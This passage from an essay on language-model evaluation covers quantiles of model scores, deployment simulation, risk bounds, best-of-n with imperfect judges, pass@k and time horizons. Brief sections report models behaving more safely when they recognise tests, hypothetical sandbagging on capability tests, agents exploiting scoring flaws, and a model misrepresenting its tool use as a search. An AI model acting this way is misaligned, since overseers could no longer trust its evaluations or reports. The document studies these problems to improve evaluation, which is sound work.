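OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often a model would misbehave after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and those tests were right 54% of the time. Difficult prompts are useful for finding failures, but they seem to be a poor guide to how common those failures are.

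The simulation was no better overall for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates had hardly changed. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users asked. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from both its own users and GPT-5.2's users, no category's rate differed between the two sets by more than a factor of about 2.5. Ordinary users' prompts therefore seem to change much less between releases than RareTrap's prompts do between surrogates. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold after a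 major change, such as the arrival of new tools. Their main sample also leaves out business customers, developers using the API, and conversations with attached files.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At the volume of 2.5 billion messages a day mentioned earlier, a failure at that limit would happen about 12,500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would be missing from about 90% of samples of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, but this wouldn't reveal failures that arise only when people use new features in ways that don't resemble any old conversation.

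### Guarantees about a quantile

Risk control methods attach a guarantee to a low quantile. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, produce a bound such that

P(true quantile ≥ reported bound) ≥ 95%

The original bounds are for losses, where higher is worse, so upper bounds on losses become lower bounds on scores here. The 95% refers to the random choice of the sample. If an evaluator repeated the procedure many times, the bound would be wrong in at most one repetition in twenty.

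The order-statistic interval gives the same kind of guarantee for one quantile chosen in advance. Quantile Risk Control covers the whole curve, like the bands described earlier. For every k, it sets an upper limit on the share of the model's answers that score below the k-th lowest score in the sample. With 95% probability, all the limits hold at once. They combine into a single cautious curve, and any quantile or tail average of that curve is a valid bound. To compare several models, the evaluator applies Bonferroni's correction.

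These guarantees can be very cautious. In one image-recognition experiment, Snell and colleagues guaranteed an average loss in the tail of at most 0.42, but the actual figure was 0.21. A bound on a tail average also requires the score scale to have a minimum, because the sample may have missed a few much worse answers. Even if 1,000 sampled answers all score 80, this result is still plausible at the 95% level when up to 0.3% of the model's answers would score 0. A lower bound on the mean of the worst 1% therefore can't be higher than about 56.

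Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) use the same mathematics in *Prompt Risk Control* to choose a system prompt. In one experiment with 20 candidate instructions and 3,500 user queries, they required the toxicity score to be at most 0.05 for 92.5% of replies, with 95% confidence. The instruction that produced the most helpful replies on average failed this requirement. The reply at its 92.5% quantile of toxicity suggested a bomb as a way to sabotage a roller coaster. The method selected an instruction that met the requirement, and with it the model refused the same request.

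Even so, a guarantee for 92.5% of replies does not limit how toxic the other 7.5% can be. Zollo and colleagues also note that it gives no assurance to any individual user, because nobody knows in advance who will get the bad replies.

A more recent method bounds the risk in a batch of future answers. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, start from the fact that if past and future scores are independent draws from the same distribution, without ties, every way of slotting the future scores between the past ones is equally likely. It follows that for n past and m future answers,

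P(no future answer scores below the lowest past one) = n / (n + m)

After a test of 1,000 answers, the next 1,000 have an even chance of including one worse than any in the test. For the next million, the chance is 99.9%. So users will almost certainly see an answer worse than the worst one in the test, even if the guarantee's assumptions hold.

In experiments on images and short texts, the bounds from Shi and colleagues were much tighter than those from Snell and colleagues. An alternative based on large-sample approximations kept the risk within its limit only about 84% of the time, below its stated confidence level. Shi and colleagues still assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

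### What happens to the guarantees when prompts change

Zollo and colleagues tested their method on a shift from ordinary queries to ones written to provoke harmful replies. The upper bound on median toxicity from the ordinary queries was 0.00078, but the observed median on the provocative queries was 0.00083. The violation was small, but the median is the easiest quantile to bound.

They also developed a correction that estimates how much more common each kind of query is in the new population, then resamples the old queries to match. This produced a valid bound of 0.015, about 19 times the observed value. It required nearly 39,000 queries from the new population, but no scores for the replies. A company expanding into a new market could collect such a sample, but not from attackers who have not yet tried anything.

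The median does not reliably predict how far a tail will move. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) examined how a model's risk scores, where higher is worse, varied between types of prompt. On multiple-choice exams, the median risk ranged from 0.10 to 0.55 between subject areas, but the 90% quantile stayed between 0.955 and 0.980. On prompts that might draw toxic text, the 90% quantile was 0.004 for the quarter of prompts rated least toxic and 0.583 for the quarter rated most toxic.

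Even a change in the developer's own instructions can invalidate a guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a confidence threshold below which a model declines to answer, to keep the risk below 10%. The threshold still worked when the instructions became more formal, but the risk rose to 20.3% when the model was instructed to reason step by step. Setting a new threshold with a few hundred labelled examples lowered the risk to 6.7%.

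Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold as results come in. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), this reduced violations under gradual change from 15 of 25 set-ups to 1 of 25. It didn't help when the system moved to an entirely different dataset, where both the fixed and the adjusted thresholds missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 runs. The average risk on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so the system could meet the target only by declining almost every question. Adjustment also requires some failures to happen first, so it is unsuitable for preventing a catastrophe.

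### Comparing models on the same prompts

A defender of low quantiles could accept all this and argue that evaluators mostly need to compare models. If two models answer the same prompts and the same judge scores them, neither has an easier test, so the comparison may be fair even if both failure rates would be different in real use from what they were in the test.

If one model does at least as well as another on every kind of prompt, it does at least as well under any mix of them. Otherwise the ranking can depend on the mix. Suppose an old version of a model fails on 0.5% of everyday prompts and 2% of medical ones, while a new version fails on 0.1% and 10%. If 2% of prompts are medical, the overall failure rates are 0.53% for the old version and 0.30% for the new one. If 10% are medical, they are 0.65% and 1.09%. The new version looks safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second,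 and its 1% quantile drops from an acceptable score to a failing one. The order changes when medical prompts reach about 5% of the total. An evaluator who reports results for each kind of prompt separately lets readers apply their own mix.

Comparisons on a fixed set of prompts seem informative but far from decisive. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of people's chats with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of cases, the results correctly predicted which of two newer models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. In Eshra and colleagues' study, only two models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, answered prompts from two shared surrogates. The models ranked in the same order with both surrogates for both behaviours, although one estimate changed by a factor of 56.

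A fixed set of prompts is therefore most useful for checking a new version before it replaces an old one, if users are likely to keep asking similar things. Scores on those prompts are much weaker evidence about which model would better resist an attacker, who would search each model separately for its weakest point.

### Models that recognise tests

The comparison can also fail if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

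A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while answering. But in tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included thoughts about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. It included explicit statements that GPT-5.2 was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. A monitoring model also judged more often in these tests than in simulated deployment that such thoughts had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The study doesn't establish how much they changed the failure rate.

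If two models recognise tests equally often and react in the same way, a test may still rank them correctly even though both look safer than they are. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when only one model recognises tests and behaves more safely in them. Suppose an old version fails on 2% of prompts, both in tests and in real use. A new version fails on 5% in real use but recognises 90% of test prompts and never fails on those, so its failure rate in the test is 0.5%. If failures score 10 and other answers score 80, the test gives a 1% quantile of 10 for the old version and 80 for the new one, although the new version fails two and a half times as often in real use. A larger test would estimate these quantiles more precisely but would not correct the ranking.

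Simulated conversations reduce this problem because they start from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real ones. Evaluators outside the company can't access its recent conversations, but they can use public ones. They can also check whether some of the models being compared recognise the prompts as a test more easily than others.

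### Failures beyond the quantile

Even with the right prompts, a quantile doesn't measure how bad the answers beyond it are. In RareTrap's results for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the longest 1% of answers started at about 1,270 tokens, which is not a serious problem, but almost all the answers beyond that cutoff ran to at least 20,000 tokens.

A tail average does account for how bad these answers are, but the scoring scale limits how much a catastrophe can affect it. On a scale from 0 to 100, a useless answer and one that helps someone build a weapon might both score 0. If one answer in a million drops from 40 to 0, the average of the worst 1% falls by only 0.004 points. Yet if a catastrophic answer does a million times as much harm as a rude one, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe causes 100 times as much expected harm as a 1% chance of rudeness.

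A safer approach is to define several levels of severity and report a failure probability for each, with an upper limit. For example, an evaluator might report that 1% of 3,000 answers were rude and that none gave dangerous instructions, which for a sample of this size puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the probability of dangerous instructions. Readers would then see that the test provides little information about the most serious failures.

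### Training on a chosen quantile

Developers can also use low quantiles as training targets. Training on human preferences usually maximises the average reward, which can leave rare bad outputs in place. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets developers request improvements at any quantile, or at several quantiles of different qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The method adds terms to the reward to enforce these targets. Wang and colleagues report large improvements in the targeted tails on conversation and programming tasks, with no loss of overall performance.

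This is a sensible way to reduce common failures, but it makes the targeted quantile a weaker measure of safety. Suppose a developer wants to raise model B's 5% quantile from 52.3 to 60. About 15.9% of its answers score 60 or below. Training could meet the target by lifting the best of these, 11% of all answers, to just above 60. The remaining 4.9% could stay the same or even get worse. If the reward comes from an LLM judge, the model may also learn to write answers that the judge overrates.

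Training on more of the distribution makes this harder. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes an earlier method that trains on the average reward in the tail, so the worst answers count too. The paper's own method trains one model that takes the desired level of caution as an input, so a developer can change that level without retraining. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu and Joshi, 2026) uses stochastic dominance to constrain the whole distribution of harm. Chittepu and Joshi report that their model gave less harmful answers than one trained with a constraint on average harm, including on a separate set of harmful requests.

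After such training, the evaluator should test the model on new prompts with a different judge and check quantiles below the one the developer targeted. If the 5% quantile has risen by 8 points but the 1% quantile has not changed, the training has made moderately bad answers less common without improving the worst ones.

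## What a high quantile says about best-case capability

The high quantiles of a model's scores describe its best answers, which a user who asks once will rarely see. To get one reliably, the user has to ask many times and recognise the best answer. A high quantile also measures the model only as the evaluator ran it, and better prompts, better tools or more computation might produce better answers.

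### How many tries a quantile is worth

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The best of n independent answers scores below the u-quantile only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The median score of the best answer is where uⁿ equals one half, at the 0.5^(1/n) quantile. This is the 93rd percentile for n = 10 and the 99.3rd for n = 100. Conversely, the 95th percentile is the typical score of the best of about 14 answers, and the 99th percentile is the typical score of the best of about 69.

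For the invented models, the best of ten answers has a median score of 77.5 for A and 90 for B. B's lead grows from 2 points on a single answer to 12.5 because its scores are more spread out. Each extra try helps less than the one before. If scores are normally distributed, the best answer is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with ten tries, 2.5 with a hundred and 3.2 with a thousand.

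These figures apply when all n answers are to the same prompt, so the relevant quantile is that prompt's. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are easy and always get answers that score 90, while the other half are hard and always get answers that score 50. The pooled 95% quantile is 90, but someone with a hard prompt will get answers that score 50 however often they ask.

An evaluator who has collected m answers to a prompt can estimate the result of best-of-n without drawing new ones, by averaging over every possible choice of n answers from the m:

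estimated best-of-n = Σ C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n) × (quality of the answer ranked j-th from the bottom)

where the sum runs over j from n to m. If m equals n, the whole estimate depends on the single top-ranked answer, so the evaluator needs many more answers than the number of tries. Sampling error is otherwise the same problem at the top of the distribution as at the bottom.

### Recognising the best answer

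A programmer with thorough tests can run a model a hundred times and discard the programs that fail. Mathematicians can do the same with software that checks proofs, and Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of what frontier models now achieve. In such cases, a high quantile is close to the quality a user can get.

Without a reliable checker, somebody has to read the answers. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* recounts how two mathematicians, Jang and Ryu, used ChatGPT in 2025 to help prove a result about an optimisation algorithm. About 80% of its arguments were wrong, and the mathematicians had to find the good ones themselves.

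An LLM judge can sometimes pick out a correct solution. For each research-level problem in the same paper, the judge had to rank nine model-written solutions, of which four were correct. A random choice would be right 44% of the time, and someone who could recognise a correct solution would be right every time. The solution that GPT-OSS-120B scored highest was correct 67% of the time, compared with 8% for AceMath-72B, a reward model specialised in mathematics. The paper's own method gives each solution to a model as a worked example and measures how well the model then solves closely related problems with known answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, this method raised the figure from 67% to 76%.

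A poor checker can also make a model look more capable than it is. If a set of tests wrongly passes 1% of faulty programs, a model that can't do the task at all still has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. All-k-correct, often written pass^k, is the probability that every one of them does. If an evaluator has m answers to a task and c are correct, the estimates are

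pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

all-k-correct = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

For example, suppose four of six answers are correct and k is 4. Any four of the six answers must include at least two correct ones, so pass@4 is 100%. Only one of the 15 possible sets of four is entirely correct, so the all-four-correct rate is about 7%.

If the true chance of success on a task is q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ and all-k-correct is qᵏ. The evaluator has to calculate both for each task before averaging, because models with the same average accuracy can gain very different amounts from extra tries. Suppose a steady model always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the rest, while an erratic model has a 20% chance of solving any task on each try.

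| Tries | At least one success: steady | At least one success: erratic | All correct: steady | All correct: erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 40% | 4% |
| 3 | 40% | 49% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 40% | 0.00001% |

The steady model is twice as good on one try, but the erratic model overtakes it on the third. The steady model is therefore better for someone who needs the first answer to be right, but the erratic model suits anyone who has a reliable checker and can wait for several tries. Pooled quantiles would not show this reversal, because both models have a median of 0 and a 95% quantile of 1.

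Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, ran GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, ten tries would almost guarantee at least one success on each. With its actual results, retrying would raise the success rate only to about two thirds, unless more tries than METR made would solve some of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

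### The case against pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that pass@k gives unstable rankings, especially when k is close to the number of answers collected. They also object that it has no simple formula for its uncertainty. They propose estimating each question's success probability with Bayesian statistics. Starting from the assumption that all probabilities are equally likely, c successes in m tries give an estimate of

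p̃ = (c + 1) / (m + 2)

The benchmark score is the average of p̃ over all M questions, with variance

(1/M²) × Σ p̃(1 − p̃) / (m + 3)

The method also handles graded answers by counting how many fall into each grade. For right-or-wrong answers, it ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so it mainly adds a measure of uncertainty.

Hariri and colleagues tested it on eleven models and four mathematics competitions, with 80 tries at each question. They counted how many tries it took for the ranking to match the final one and stay that way. On the HMMT competition this took 44 tries on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO it took 27, compared with about 49. Models with similar accuracy took far more tries to rank reliably. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% came out in the right order 84% of the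 time after 80 tries, and it took about 200 tries to reach 95%.

The warning about noise is sound, but the comparison favours the Bayesian method because both methods had to match a final ranking based on average accuracy, which is the chance of success on one try. Pass@k measures the chance of at least one success in k tries. In the invented example, the Bayesian method would quickly rank the steady model first with high confidence, which would be the wrong choice for someone who can check ten answers. Its variance also covers only luck on a fixed set of questions, and a different competition might favour a different model.

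An evaluator could calculate a Bayesian estimate of pass@k itself, but the result would depend heavily on the starting assumption. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, the same assumption implies a 48% chance of at least one success in the next ten tries, which seems far too optimistic for a hard problem. It is probably better to report ordinary pass@k for a few values of k, with intervals from resampling the questions, and to collect several times more answers than the largest k.

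### When an imperfect judge chooses

Judge errors matter more when the judge chooses the answer. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the judge adds an independent normal error with standard deviation τ. If eₙ is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the answer with the highest judge score has

average judged score = eₙ √(σ² + τ²)

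average true quality = eₙ σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

both measured from the model's mean. If the errors are as large as the true spread, so that σ and τ are both 1, the best of 100 answers has an average judged score of about 3.5 but an average true quality of only about 1.8. Half of its apparent advantage is luck with the judge. A perfect judge would find an answer 2.5 above the mean, and would need only 16 answers to find one at 1.8.

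Even a corrected quantile can overstate the quality of the answers that best-of-n selects. With the same judge, enough human ratings could correct the 99% quantile from 3.3 to its true value of 2.3. But the answers that the judge places at its 99% quantile, which are the ones someone relying on it will get, have an average true quality of only 1.6. To measure what best-of-n delivers, an evaluator should let the judge choose an answer to each prompt and then have people rate the chosen answers.

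With normal errors, drawing more answers still helps, but more slowly. Other kinds of error can stop or reverse the improvement. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on training with imperfect rewards. They modelled an answer's score as the sum of its true quality and an independent error, selected answers scoring above a threshold, and raised the threshold without limit. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected answers also grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and much more so than quality, their average quality falls back to that of a random answer, because nearly every extreme score then comes from a huge error.

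Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and the scores from both seemed to have light tails. Starling-7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama-2-7B-chat looked roughly normal, though its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. Kwa and colleagues took the light tails as a sign that the errors in the scores were light-tailed too, but cautioned that these errors were probably not independent of quality.

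Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extended the theory to best-of-n with a limited range of quality. Write r(u) for the average true quality of answers at the quantile u of the judge's scores. The average quality of the chosen answer is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ moves towards u = 1. With 64 answers, nearly half of it is above the 99th percentile. Drawing more answers can therefore make the result worse only if r(u) falls somewhere, meaning that a higher judge score goes with lower quality. The outcome depends on the judge's errors:

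| Judge error | Quality of the chosen answer as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace, with thicker tails | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the average of a random answer |
| Normal, but largest on the worst answers | Can end up below a random answer |

With normal errors, each extra point of error is less likely than the one before, so a very high score is good evidence of a good answer. With heavy-tailed errors, a huge error is hardly less likely than a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score is weak evidence of quality. The heavy-tailed case is the most worrying because ordinary checks of the judge may not reveal it. In one of Gui and colleagues' heavy-tailed simulations, best-of-n got worse as n grew, even though the judge still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

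They found few such failures on real answers when they tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. With Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the success rate by 16.5 percentage points. Starling-7B is from the same family as the reward model whose scores had looked safely light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Using the spread of the top scores to predict where drawing fewer answers would help did worse than guessing. An evaluator needs to know which answers are correct to find out whether a judge's highest scores can be trusted.

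*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) found failures more often. It tested three small open-weight models with several reward models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt, on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As the number of answers grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell. Some of the disagreement may come from the much larger pools of answers. If a judge goes wrong only in the top 0.1% of its scores, the highest-scoring of 32 answers falls in that range 3% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,024 falls there 64% of the time. Gui and colleagues warn against assuming that best-of-n keeps improving beyond the number of answers tested.

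Limiting how high scores can go may help. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a reward model steered another model's choice of words instead of choosing among finished answers. With strong steering and no limit on the reward, GPT-4 judged the steered answers at least as good as unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. A tight limit on the reward prevented this decline. The usual 0–100 scale also limits scores, but when many answers get full marks, the judge's scores give no basis for choosing among them.

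### Best-case scores that hide unreliability

*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a best-case measure can reveal little about easy tasks. Its questions form 136 families of four closely related versions, and Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one screening model had failed it. Eleven of the twelve best models had a 100% chance of at least one success in sixteen tries at a family, and the other had a 99.3% chance. The chance of getting all sixteen right ranged from 63.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though these two models were only 6.6 percentage points apart on a single try.

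If every answer from the five best models had the same independent chance of being right, about 97%, they would get all sixteen right about 60% of the time. They actually did so 86% of the time, because many failures were repeated failures on the same question. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six recorded tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Retrying can help only with the second half. In most families where one of the twelve best models had any failure, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time.

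A model can fail the all-correct measure for reasons that have little to do with ability. A single refusal fails a whole family, and refusals alone lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. If a judge wrongly rejected 0.3% of right answers at random, a perfect model would fail nearly 5% of families. People also make mistakes on these questions. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original versions right, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three of four people could answer.

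### Why a high quantile is only a lower bound

A good answer shows that a model can produce one, but a model that fails to might have succeeded under different conditions. Evaluators call the search for those conditions elicitation. Kelly and colleagues, for example, gave the models no search engine or code execution, so their results do not show how well the models would count or sort with those tools.

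Each model was tested with different amounts of reasoning before answering. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from getting all sixteen answers right in 35.3% of families to 67.6%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 8.0% with no reasoning to 44.7% with a lot. The gains depended on the task. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning lowered its result on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on visual tasks only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The chance of at least one success hardly changed, because it was already close to 100%.

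The amount of reasoning can also change which model looks best. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra got all sixteen right in 92.4% of families and Gemini 4 Neon in 85.8%. At the low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra dropped to about 73%, while Gemini 4 Neon stayed around 86%. Testing both models at only one setting would miss this reversal.

Evaluators have even more choices to make when they test agents on long tasks. Before its main tests, METR tries each model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. After the main tests, it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. Using separate tasks is sensible because choosing the scaffold on the main tests would inflate the result, just as choosing the luckiest prompt wording would. But METR can try only a few set-ups, and users may later find better ones.

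Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would be harder to deal with. If a model recognised a capability test and held back on 99.9% of its answers, 100 samples would contain no genuine attempt about 90% of the time. The 99% quantile would then reflect only answers on which the model held back. More samples from the same prompt help only if the model sometimes fails to hold back. Otherwise, an evaluator would have to change the prompt, the setting or the model itself.

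The lower bound also depends on the scores being genuine. An agent can get full marks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and such cases are most likely among the highest scores. METR therefore searches its results for them, automatically and by hand, and has several people review the suspicious ones. Without such checks, a high quantile could overstate what a model can do as well as understate it.

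### Time horizons are not score quantiles

METR's best-known results look like quantiles but measure something different. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon. To find them, it fits a curve for the chance of success:

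P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve reaches 80%, is h / 4^(1/b).

A quantile is the score at a chosen share of answers, whereas a time horizon is the task length at a chosen success rate. An 80% horizon is not an 80th percentile, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon because it requires more reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Extending the curve that gives these figures would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort them.

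As with quantiles, which model is best can depend on the level chosen. According to tdo, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon before GPT-5, at 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. But o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. These gaps are small for such an uncertain measure, so the reversal may not be real.

The original paper estimated that leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR had already warned in May 2026 that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using.

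The trend seems to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Equal ratios between horizons also may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.
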